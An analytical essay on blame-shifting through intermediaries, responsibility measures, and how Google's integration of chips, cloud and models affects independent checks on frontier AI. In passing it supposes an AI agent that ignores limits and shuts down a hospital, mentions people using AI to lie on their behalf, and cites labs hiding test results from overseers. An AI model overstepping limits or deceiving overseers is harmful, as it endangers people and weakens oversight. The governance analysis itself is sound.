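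One reason for the remaining leniency may be that people don't stop to ask why a company would use a go-between. In another version, Paharia and colleagues suggested to participants that the seller might have wanted to avoid bad press. People who read this before rating the company judged it more harshly (5.42) than people who read it afterwards (4.40). A company that raised the price itself was rated 6.36.

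### How the punishment falls when someone delegates

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, charged students in Zurich for punishing one another, whereas a harsh rating is free to give. The students played in groups of four, made up of a "dictator", who moved first, a delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair split gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each.

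The dictator could choose a split or hand the choice to the delegate, who couldn't refuse. A randomly chosen receiver could then spend one point to take away up to seven points from the other players, divided among them in any way. The averages below come from 144 players.

| What happened | Points taken from dictator | Points taken from delegate | Dictator's final points | Delegate's final points |
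|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 | 4.73 | 8.25 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 | 7.69 | 5.04 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 | 4.76 | 4.80 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 | 4.81 | 4.85 |

A dictator who chose the unfair split gained four points over the fair one but lost slightly more than that in punishment. About 40 per cent of delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76, or 5.93 points, which was more than could be expected from making either choice in person.

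Many dictators seem to have anticipated this. In this game 56 per cent of them delegated, compared with 17 per cent in a version where nobody could punish. When another 96 students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. The receivers had plenty of time to notice this, but they didn't start punishing dictators more for delegating.

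Delegation shifted punishment from the dictator to the delegate without reducing the total. Receivers took about 5.0 points from the pair when the dictator was unfair and 5.3 when the delegate was. Paharia and colleagues suspected that people think of blame as a fixed quantity to share out, and these totals fit that idea. However, each receiver could take at most seven points in total, so a receiver who wanted to punish both players severely could not.

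Bartling and Fischbacher explained the pattern with a measure that holds players responsible for an outcome to the extent that their moves made it more likely. Based on how people played, the unfair split had a 39 per cent chance before anyone moved. Delegating raised this to 40 per cent, and a delegate who chose the unfair split raised it to 100. The dictator therefore caused about 2 per cent of the increase and the delegate the rest. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the players' intentions or on how unequal the result was. But dictators who delegated took about a quarter of the punishment, far more than 2 per cent. Receivers may have blamed them for not choosing the fair split when they could have.

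In one variation the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. Dictators lost 2.98 points when the die picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. They could shift some blame onto chance, though less than onto a person. A developer that blames its model for behaving unpredictably is trying to do something similar, and people may well see an AI agent as more like a delegate than a die.

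Receivers also paid little attention to risk. A dictator who delegated took the same gamble with the receivers' money whether the delegate turned out to be fair or unfair, but lost 1.31 points if the delegate was unfair and only 0.24 if the delegate was fair. If the public thinks about frontier models in the same way, a company that takes a reckless risk will attract very little blame if no harm results.

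### Blaming an intermediary who had no choice

The delegates in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, so receivers understandably blamed them. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that people are punished less when they act through an intermediary, even one who can do nothing. In his main game, which 64 people played, the first player could divide $10 with a poorer player or sell an intermediary the right to divide it. A fourth player could then cut the first player's earnings.

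First players who kept the whole $10 lost an average of $5.22 to punishment. Those who sold the right for $10 lost only $4.30, although that price left the intermediary nothing to share. First players who kept $7 and gave the poorer player $3 lost $2.03, while those who sold the right for $7 to an intermediary who then kept everything lost $1.91. The punishment was about the same even though the poorer player got nothing in the second case, as if the punishers looked only at what the first player had earned.

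Punishers in Coffman's game set a punishment for each of the 27 possible results, and receivers in Zurich set one for every situation that could arise. Both groups considered direct and indirect cases and were still more lenient in the indirect ones. Comparing cases removed this leniency for the people who read all four versions of the drug story, but it doesn't always do so.

*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) changed the Zurich game so that the delegate could only choose between two unfair splits. Dictators who delegated were still punished less and earned more than those who chose an unfair split themselves, and receivers punished the delegate for a situation the dictator had created. Receivers did not punish the delegate when the delegate only triggered a random draw.

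Delegation does not always reduce punishment. In a variant where the first player let a third party take the money from the poorer player, Coffman found no reliable difference in punishment. First players who ended up with $10 lost $4.08 without the third party and $3.67 with it, but those who ended up with $9 lost more with the third party. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce someone else's decision, and receivers punished both more, apparently because of how the spokespeople delivered the news. A company that wants to shift blame seems to need a partner that makes the decision, or at least appears to, not one that only announces it.

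An impersonal process can also reduce blame. In an experiment reported in *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017), sellers punished a powerful buyer less for a low price when an auction set it than when the buyer dictated it.

### Whether people behave worse when they can delegate

Shifting blame can affect how people are treated, not only reputations. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher's explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

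Their own game had a less gloomy result. When receivers could punish, 61 per cent of groups ended up with the fair split if dictators could delegate, and 63 per cent if they couldn't. Delegation protected the dictators without making the receivers noticeably worse off. The results probably differ because the Zurich dictators had to take whichever delegate they were given, and most delegates were fair. People who hire repeatedly can look for an agent who will be selfish on their behalf, and agents who want the work have a reason to do so.

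In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to decide how much to give or pass that decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Some people may keep a decision because they want to be selfish. A company that insists on controlling every step isn't necessarily acting from a sense of responsibility.

Szymczak (2026) paid agents a flat wage and let them give money to a third party or take it away. On average they took money, and agents with more generous personalities gave no more than the others. The contract terms set by the people who hired them affected their choices, even though nobody could enforce those terms. If labs respond the same way, the revenue targets and milestones in their financing deals could influence them more than the legal wording suggests.

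Customers may behave like employers, though the evidence is weaker. Paharia and colleagues asked 743 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to pay for cleaning at less than the minimum wage. People were slightly more willing to use a firm charging $6.50 an hour (3.61) than to hire a cleaner directly for $7 (3.05), but the difference just missed statistical significance. People who saw both offers preferred to hire the cleaner directly.

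People can also delegate dishonest acts to machines. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when they could have a machine report the rolls and give it only a broad goal, such as making more money, without telling it to lie. Users can feel less responsible for what a model does even when one company owns the whole path from chip to model.

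### Feeling that one's choice makes no difference

People can also feel less responsible without delegating anything if they think the harm will happen whatever they do. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. The participants learned only afterwards that the laboratory had no use for the mice and would otherwise have gassed them all.

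Of the 124 participants who each decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others had chosen. If even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Of these participants, 58.6 per cent took it, and every mouse in every group died. People who thought the rest of their group would probably spare the mice, so that their own choice would decide whether the mice lived, were much less likely to take the money.

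Falk and colleagues describe the reasoning with a short formula. Let *c* be how much the deaths would trouble someone, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to them, and let *p* be the chance that everyone else in the group refuses the money. Someone who cares only about consequences takes it if

*c* ≤ 1/*p*

A person who is certain to be decisive (*p* = 1) refuses if the deaths matter more to them than €10. A person who sees a one-in-four chance of being decisive refuses only if the deaths matter more than €40. Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14 per cent of the participants refused regardless of what they believed about the others. They found the same effect when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer, and it grew when participants repeated that experiment. When people decided in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone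 else had already taken it.

The eight group members differ from the companies in a supply chain because one greedy member was enough to kill the mice, whereas a model needs chips, servers and a lab together. If a lab had only one possible supplier of chips and one of servers, either could stop it by refusing, just as the person deciding alone could save the mice.

The mouse experiment is a better model of competition between suppliers of the same thing. Anthropic rents computing from several companies, so Amazon can tell itself that Google or SpaceX would fill the gap if it refused. Google can't reason like that about Gemini, because it supplies the computing itself. But like every other developer, it can still tell itself that a rival will release a dangerous model if it doesn't.

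### Blame given and blame deserved

These experiments measure how people assign blame, not who deserves it, and people can all agree and still be wrong. If receivers had punished only the youngest player in each group, that would have shown how receivers behave, but it would have been no reason to think the youngest player was guilty.

Some of the leniency is easy to defend. A Zurich dictator who delegated left the receivers a 60 per cent chance of a fair result, and the delegate then made a free and informed choice. Hart and Honoré would also treat the delegate's choice as intervening between the dictator's act and the harm. It is much harder to defend the leniency towards dictators whose delegates had no fair option, or towards Coffman's sellers who left the intermediary nothing to share, because only the first player could have prevented the unfair result.

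Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency is a bias, partly because people reverse their own verdicts when they see both cases. They add that a verdict reached by comparison isn't automatically better, since comparing can distract people from things that matter. Their stronger evidence is that people remain lenient even when the company knows what will happen and controls it. Anyone defending the leniency must then explain why the mere presence of another company should reduce blame.

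There is also a case for blaming the people who carry out a decision. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) points out that they cause the outcome directly and know what they are trying to achieve, even if they don't know why. A lab that releases a dangerous model deserves blame for these reasons, whoever finances it. Blaming the lab need not reduce its investor's share of the blame.

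These findings should make us less confident in arguments for the intermediary excuse that rely on intuition. Philosophers often test a principle by asking whether what it implies about a case seems right, and many people find it obvious that a supplier is less to blame than whoever uses what it supplies. If people have the same intuition when the intermediary is powerless, it is poor evidence for the principle. The excuse may still be sound in a particular case, but its defenders need to show that the partner was really free or that the supplier was really ignorant.

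### From students to companies

The findings about blame apply to companies more easily than the findings about conduct. The drug stories were already about companies, and some of the people who judged them were ordinary adults rather than students. Coffman has extended his results to business, and IGC's *Lucas Coffman* gives the example that people blame Apple less when it outsources iPod production. But rating an imaginary company is very different from suing a real one or giving up its products.

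Conduct in these experiments is harder to extrapolate to companies. A student in Zurich stood to gain twelve francs from the unfair split, while Amazon has billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic. A larger gain is a stronger temptation, but it also makes the motive easier to see, and Paharia and colleagues found that people are less lenient once they think about motives. The students were also anonymous, and most played only once, whereas a company has a reputation that blame can damage. That could make it more careful or keener to pass the blame on.

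The games also leave out most of what makes frontier AI difficult. Players knew exactly what harm each choice would do, while a lab has to judge an uncertain danger from imperfect tests. The dictator and the delegate always earned the same amount from the split, so their financial interests matched, whereas Amazon and Anthropic are competitors as well as partners.

With those reservations, the results suggest how people would react if an AI agent shut down a hospital after its developer had ignored bad test results. If the agent ran on Gemini, people would direct most of their anger at Google, which would be in the position of the dictator who chose the unfair split. If it ran on Claude, they would direct most of it at Anthropic, and Amazon would probably attract little, even if it had known about the tests. The gap between Google and Amazon would narrow if journalists compared the two cases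 or asked why Amazon had left the decision to a partner. It would also narrow if the attacker had bought access to Claude from Amazon itself, because people might then see Amazon as acting directly.

The prediction about safety is weaker. In the Zurich games without delegation, the threat of punishment raised the share of fair choices from 35 to 63 per cent. Google can't hand the release of Gemini to a partner, so fear of blame gives it a stronger reason to be careful than it gives a cloud company with a partner lab. But the partner lab fears blame too, as the delegates did, and most delegates chose fairly. The effect on safety also depends heavily on why the cloud company picked its partner. The results of Hamman and colleagues give reason to worry about investors who look for a lab to take risks they don't want to take themselves, but little reason to worry about an investor that chose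 a lab for its caution.

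## Whether merging firms concentrates responsibility

The receivers in Zurich punished as though they had a fixed amount of blame to hand out. Many people think about companies in the same way. On this fixed-total view, a merger concentrates responsibility by adding the companies' shares together. If a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab would together bear all the responsibility for a disaster, then Google, which fills all three roles, would bear all of it alone.

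Other people think that each party can be fully responsible. If two men throw a third off a bridge, each has committed a murder. On this view, three separate companies could each be fully responsible for the same disaster, whereas a company that does the work of all three, such as Google, would be the only one responsible. A merger would concentrate responsibility only in that fewer companies would have to answer for the harm. The merged company need not be more to blame than each of the three would have been.

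To go further, we need a way to score each company's part. Two formulas, one from computer science and one from economics, are precise enough to show what happens to the scores when companies merge.

### How close a company came to being decisive

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) shows how this kind of test can fail, using the example of two factories that each dump enough pollutant to kill the local fish. The fish would have died whatever either owner did alone, so neither owner is responsible under the test. But a company that owned both factories could have saved the fish by dumping nothing. In this case, a merger creates responsibility that nobody had before under the test.

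Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replaced the yes-or-no test with a score:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In an actual 6–5 win, *k* is 0 and each of the six people who voted for the winner scores 1. Anyone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

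If a model could not have existed without one company's chips, another's servers and a third's training, each company scores 1. If the three merge, the merged company also scores 1, so the merger does not change the score of a strictly necessary company. The separate scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Competing developers are rarely necessary in this way. Suppose three developers each release an agent that can break into hospitals, and any one of the agents would have been enough for an attack. Each developer would have been necessary only if the other two had not released their agents, so *k* is 2 and each scores 1/3. If two of the developers merge, *k* falls to 1 and the merged company scores 1/2. The third developer's score also rises to 1/2, although it has done nothing new. Google's integration is different because it combines chips and a cloud with a model,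 which leaves the number of rival developers unchanged. In this example, Google would score 1/3 even if it bought all its chips from Nvidia.

The formula depends only on the fewest changes that would make a factor decisive. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) points out that measures of this sort rate a factor that matters in a single combination of three above one that matters in hundreds of combinations of four. They also ignore how many other factors were equally decisive. The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern conceded that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and suggested that a measure called the Shapley value could distinguish such elections.

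### Dividing a fixed total

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to share out what a group produces together. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use it to share out the cost of a harm. Imagine that the companies involved join one at a time, in a random order. Whichever company's arrival first makes the harm possible gets all the responsibility for that order, and its Shapley value is its average over every possible order. In symbols, company *i* gets

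Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

where *n* is the number of companies, *n*! is the number of orders in which they can join, and the sum runs over every group *S* that includes *i*. The size of the group is *s*, and *v*(*S*) is 1 if the group could bring about the harm by itself and 0 if it couldn't.

A lab that can train its model on either of two clouds makes a simple example.

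| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the harm possible |
|---|---|
| Lab, cloud A, cloud B | Cloud A |
| Lab, cloud B, cloud A | Cloud B |
| Cloud A, lab, cloud B | Lab |
| Cloud B, lab, cloud A | Lab |
| Cloud A, cloud B, lab | Lab |
| Cloud B, cloud A, lab | Lab |

The lab's share is 2/3 and each cloud's is 1/6. Ferey and Dehez get the same shares for three firms that pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a salmon pond, where anything over 75 units is lethal. Under the but-for test, only the biggest polluter would be liable, even though its 50 units would not have been lethal alone.

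If cloud A buys the lab, the merged company can cause the harm without cloud B, so its share of responsibility is 1. Before the merger, the lab and cloud A had a combined share of 5/6. Cloud B's share falls from 1/6 to 0, although it still rents the same servers to the same people.

The result is very different in a chain without substitutes. If a harm requires ASML, TSMC, a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab, it becomes possible only when the last of them joins. Each is last in a fifth of the possible orders of joining, so each has a share of 1/5. If the chip designer, the cloud company and the lab then merge into something like Google, three companies are left, and each is last in a third of the orders. The merged company's share is 1/3, down from the 3/5 its parts held together, while ASML's and TSMC's shares each rise from 1/5 to 1/3.

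This is an example of the joint-bargaining paradox, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. People who bargain as a group can end up with less than they would have got separately. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) cites Chae and Heidhues, who think this happens because the group's members give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. Each of the five companies in the chain has a veto. Merging three of them replaces their three vetoes with one, which is no stronger than ASML's.

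### Why one merger raises the share and the other lowers it

The economist Ilya Segal found the general condition in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (2003): two parties gain by merging if the other parties make them less useful to each other, and lose if the others make them more useful to each other. A lab with only one possible cloud depends on it heavily, but once cloud B exists, the lab and cloud A matter less to each other, so they gain by merging. In the chain of five, a chip designer and a cloud company can do nothing together until the other three join. Those three make the pair more useful to each other, so the pair loses by merging.

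The real industry has both features, since labs can choose between clouds but nobody can replace ASML. Adding the bottleneck suppliers to the example of the lab and two clouds gives these shares:

| Companies on the list | Lab and cloud A before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, clouds A and B | 5/6 | 1 |
| The same, and ASML | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same, ASML and TSMC | 7/20 | 1/3 |

The same merger raises the share, leaves it unchanged or lowers it, depending on how far up the supply chain we start counting. In the middle row, cloud B's 1/12 goes entirely to ASML, which was not part of the merger.

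This seems to me a good reason not to treat the Shapley value as a measure of blame.

 ASML cannot become guiltier because two companies far down the chain have signed a merger agreement.

Vidal-Puga tried to repair the paradox by letting every member of a merged group keep its right to talk, and showed in a 2012 paper that this amounts to weighting each group by its number of members. In the chain of five, the merged company then gets 3/5, as we would expect on the fixed-total view. But the weights depend on how many companies there were before the merger. Google did not form by merging a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab of equal standing, so it is unclear whether it should count as three companies, two or one. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) scores a group while still counting all five companies separately. It gives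 the three only 1/5 between them, because removing three necessary companies does no more damage than removing one.

Weights could instead reflect fault. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez connect weighted shares with an American legal approach that divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. If Google had seen the failed tests and its suppliers hadn't, Google could receive nearly all the weight. The merger would then matter much less than what Google knew and did.

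The Shapley value is better suited to dividing compensation, as Ferey and Dehez use it, than to dividing blame. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole loss, a party that never adds to the loss pays nothing, parties in the same position pay the same, and each party owes the same total whether a court treats separate harms together or apart. The first condition makes sense for compensation because the victim has lost a definite sum, but blame has no fixed total to divide.

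### "Someone else would build it"

A developer may say that if it hadn't built a dangerous model, a competitor would have. People find this argument somewhat persuasive. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) examines how the ease of replacing someone affects how responsible others hold that person.

Whether the formulas support the defence depends on which outcome we consider. If the outcome is that Gemini shuts down a particular hospital, Google scores 1, because only Google could have released Gemini. If the outcome is that some frontier model shuts down some hospital, and two competitors have released equally dangerous models, Google scores 1/3. Google's Shapley shares among the three developers are also 1 and 1/3. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that, under certain conditions, an agent's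 responsibility should not fall when the outcome becomes broader. Google's score does fall here, because the broader outcome includes harms that other developers could cause without Google.

Using the broader outcome as a defence also has an awkward consequence. All three developers need ASML's machines, so ASML scores 1 for the harm and Google only 1/3. When ASML is included, the Shapley shares are 3/4 for ASML and 1/12 for each developer. ASML, which had never seen a safety test, would have nine times the share of a developer that had ignored its own.

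A competitor that has released a dangerous model also differs from one that merely would have. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy scores 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy scores 1 if we may imagine her not throwing and Billy's rock still not hitting, and 1/2 if his perfect aim makes that unreasonable to imagine. By this measure, a willing competitor can reduce a developer's score, but not to zero.

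The families of the two patients who died in the hospital are asking about those deaths, so the narrow outcome is the right one for them. A thief can't excuse himself by showing that another thief was about to take the same wallet. But a government deciding whether to stop one developer has to consider the broader outcome, since stopping Google would protect few hospitals if two other companies released similar agents the next day. Even then, stopping Google may help if the replacements come later or have better safeguards. Each developer that stops also makes the others more decisive. If one of three stops, the scores of the remaining two rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and if another stops, the last one's score rises to 1.

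Replaceability matters more for deciding what to do than for assigning blame afterwards. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* criticises the habit of dividing the effect of a joint act by the number of people who took part, so that ten people who save ten lives get credit for one each. Derek Parfit showed why this is a mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, you are one of four people who can together save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to take your place if you leave to save ten other people by yourself. If you divide the effect equally, you get credit for 25 lives by staying and only ten by leaving, so staying looks better. But the miners will be saved either way, and the other ten will die if you stay.

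A safety-minded engineer could use Parfit's reasoning to defend taking a lab job that someone more careless would otherwise fill. That reasoning wouldn't excuse her for then approving a model she knew to be dangerous.

### What the scores leave out

Knowledge is the easiest missing element to add. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, but only one has a live bullet and none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

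Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame depends on what an agent believed about its part in a harm, so an integrated firm that knows more about the risks can be more to blame than a separate supplier. Suppose a chip vendor's product is strictly necessary for a harm, but the vendor thought there was only one chance in a thousand that its chips would contribute to such a harm. Its responsibility is 1 and its blame is 0.001. If Google, which designs chips and also trains models, had seen bad test results and put the chance at one in twenty, its responsibility would still be 1, but its blame would be 0.05, fifty times the vendor's. A company could lower its blame by refusing to look at the tests, but Chockler and Halpern also allow for a version based on what the agent should have known. Under that version, a doctor who prescribes a drug that is dangerous to people with high blood pressure can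 be blamed for the harm even if the doctor never checked the patient's blood pressure.

The scores leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was certainly among the causes of the deaths at Hiroshima, the paper notes, but to judge whether he acted wrongly we also have to ask what else he could have done. A lab that released a risky model to help contain an epidemic could get the same score as one that released it to beat a competitor by a week.

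A score for a whole company also doesn't show who controlled the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every organisation that builds or uses frontier systems to name who can stop one, not just recommend stopping it, and who answers for approving it. Merging companies may make those people easier to identify, but only if the merged company gives someone the authority to stop a system. Braham and van Hees proved in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, a procedure in which no one person dictates the result can ensure that someone is responsible for every outcome only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, one executive might answer for a model's ability to break into computers and another for its weak safeguards, with neither answering for the combination.

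Reed and colleagues suggest judging everyone in the supply chain by their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They add that holding suppliers responsible is not meant to reduce the responsibility of the business that uses the system. That is hard to reconcile with the view that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that each additional responsible party leaves less for the others.

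The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the fixed total in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He denied that anyone becomes less responsible for an outcome just because other people are responsible too. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each gunman a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Yet each did what a lone killer does, and it would be strange if his guilt were halved because someone else fired too.

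Zimmerman held the same view about a victim so tough that both bullets were needed to kill him. Every killing depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and nobody thinks the missing vest is partly responsible. One can object that the second bullet helped cause the death, whereas the missing vest was only a background condition. If so, each gunman only partly caused the death.

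Chips and training are more like the two bullets that were both necessary. If the objection is right, a chip vendor and a lab each cause part of a model's harm, and Google, which supplies both chips and training, causes more of it than either. If Zimmerman is right, a lab that knowingly releases a dangerous model is already fully responsible, so making its own chips would not add to Google's responsibility if it did the same with Gemini. His view is more convincing about the lab, which would hardly be less to blame because it rented its servers.

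## What integration does to independent checks

Running its own cloud may make a disaster more likely, even if it makes Google no guiltier than a lab that rents one, because the renting lab's suppliers can refuse to take part. A chip designer can decline to sell. A cloud company can check who its customer is, tell a government that someone has started a very large training run, and cut off the servers halfway through. No other company can do these things to Gemini's developers. TSMC could stop making Google's chips, but it can't cut off one particular training run.

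### What a cloud company can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks and airlines. Banks have to check their customers' identities, keep records and act against illegal payments, and airlines have to know who their passengers are and sometimes refuse to let them board. Under the proposal, a cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify who large customers are and what they are doing, and restrict service for customers that break the rules. It might also shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

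Cloud companies are attractive to a government because a few of them serve many developers. They can also contradict a developer that misreports its own work. Heim and colleagues thought such misreporting would become more likely as the incentives to hide results grew. If a model causes harm, the cloud company's records may help investigators find out who trained it.

A cloud company already has its customers' bills and basic technical data on how they use its machines. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job has used. But without access to the customer's code and data, the cloud company can't tell what the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. In the hospital case, the cloud company would have known that its customer was training a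 very large model, but not that the agent sometimes ignored limits on what it could attack. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let labs prove such details without revealing everything else.

### When a company is its own customer

Heim and colleagues realised that an integrated company might avoid these rules, so they insisted that its internal use must count. A large technology company shouldn't be able to avoid them by labelling its training runs "internal provisions" or by not listing itself as a customer. This loophole would be very large, because much of the most advanced AI research happens inside hyperscalers or in partnership with them.

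Closing the loophole solves the record-keeping problem, because Google can report how much computing Gemini's training uses as easily as it can report Anthropic's. Integration doesn't weaken security either, since Google has strong reason to protect Gemini from theft. Verification and enforcement are harder to preserve because Google's cloud staff and Gemini's developers answer to the same chief executive, who may decide to overlook a violation that the cloud staff discover. Banking law restricts banks' loans to their own directors because of a similar problem.

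The problem begins before a model's release, because developers use new models themselves first. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to this internal use. OpenAI's staff had already been using the model widely for some time when the outside testers finished. If a lab rents its servers, the cloud company at least has records of that period, but Google holds all the records when its staff use an unreleased Gemini model on its own machines.

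### How likely is a refusal?

A simple calculation shows what a merger could cost. Take ASML, TSMC, a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab, and suppose that a training run needs all five. Each would refuse to take part with probability 0.1, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If the chip designer, the cloud company and the lab merge, only three companies are left, and the chance falls to

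1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

The merger has cut the chance of a refusal from 41 to 27 per cent. But these figures hold only if the companies decide independently, and they may well be alarmed by the same things. If they would all refuse the same 10 per cent of runs, the chance of a refusal is 10 per cent however many companies there are.

The truth probably lies between these cases. Suppose one run in ten shows warning signs, and each company refuses such a run with probability 0.55 and any other run with probability 0.05. Each company still refuses a tenth of all runs.

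| | Five companies | Three companies, after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with warning signs that somebody refuses | 98% | 91% |
| Other runs that somebody refuses | 23% | 14% |
| All runs that somebody refuses | 30% | 22% |

The merger lets a few more of the alarming training runs go ahead, but it also keeps many of the others from being refused. This is a benefit because some of those models would have been harmless and useful. A supplier that refuses at random inconveniences everyone without making anyone much safer.

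The table's figures also depend on every company seeing the warning signs, but a separate supplier usually can't see a lab's test results. If only the lab sees them, and the other four companies refuse at their ordinary rate of 0.05, at least one company refuses in 63 per cent of the alarming runs. After the merger, the figure is 59 per cent. Hiding the test results from suppliers therefore reduces refusals far more than merging three of the companies does.

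A lab can also replace a supplier that refuses. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13, so a lab turned away by one of them can try another. If refusals are independent, as in the first calculation, and the lab can choose among three clouds and three chip designers, the probability that all three clouds refuse is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The probability is the same for the three chip designers. The chance that refusals block the run is then 27.2 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent after a merger, so nearly all the advantage of having separate companies is gone.

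A supplier's refusal can still delay a lab that has alternatives, because spare computing capacity is scarce and engineers need time to adapt a training run to different chips. But the lab may find a willing supplier abroad, which is why Heim and colleagues think their scheme would work only if many countries adopted it.

A 10 per cent chance of refusal is probably too high for the suppliers. It is hard to find a case in which a chip designer or cloud company publicly refused to serve a frontier lab because a model looked too dangerous. If each of the four suppliers has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and the lab has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one refusal is 14 per cent before the merger and 12 per cent after it.

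The most prominent interventions of 2026 came from the American government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had Anthropic restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. A government can make the same request of an integrated company such as Google, regardless of who owns the servers.

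### A company that can stop itself

Integration arguably makes stopping easier. If Google's management decides that a Gemini run is too dangerous, it can end the run the same day without a supplier's consent, then use the idle chips for other work or rent them out. Anthropic can stop too, but it would still owe its cloud providers their minimum payments.

Google also has a lot to lose. A disaster involving Gemini could damage its search, advertising and cloud businesses, and victims could sue Google, which is rich enough to pay them. A small start-up can't lose more than it owns, so it may take risks when most of the harm would fall on other people. This concern applies more to small labs than to Anthropic, which Lichtenberg reports was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price. But Google may also have a lot to lose from falling behind. If its executives expect AI to replace ordinary web search,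 they may see stopping as the greater danger.

There is little evidence so far that Google would use its freedom to stop. The Future of Life Institute reports that it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a release independently of the executives. Its reviewers also found that Google had effectively dropped the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its safety framework. They made similar complaints about Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so owning the servers doesn't explain why Google did so.

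Google DeepMind's chief executive has said that he would support a pause in frontier development, and Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option. But all three would require well-funded developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify, and no company promised to go first. Google doesn't need its suppliers' agreement to stop, but in practice it wants its competitors to agree to stop too.

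Google could strengthen its internal check by giving a safety officer the authority to stop a release. The institute recommends both an executive risk officer and an independent audit. An officer would have access to test results that an outside supplier lacks, and the developers could not switch to another officer as they could to another supplier. However, executives could replace an officer who overruled them.

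### Scarce computing and rival models

Google doesn't have enough chips to meet demand, and some of its customers compete with Gemini. According to *구글, 제미나이 전용 AI칩 개발⋯기존 TPU와 병행 생산* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on The Information's reporting, Google also restricted how much Meta could use its AI models. So Google can turn customers down, at least when it is short of capacity.

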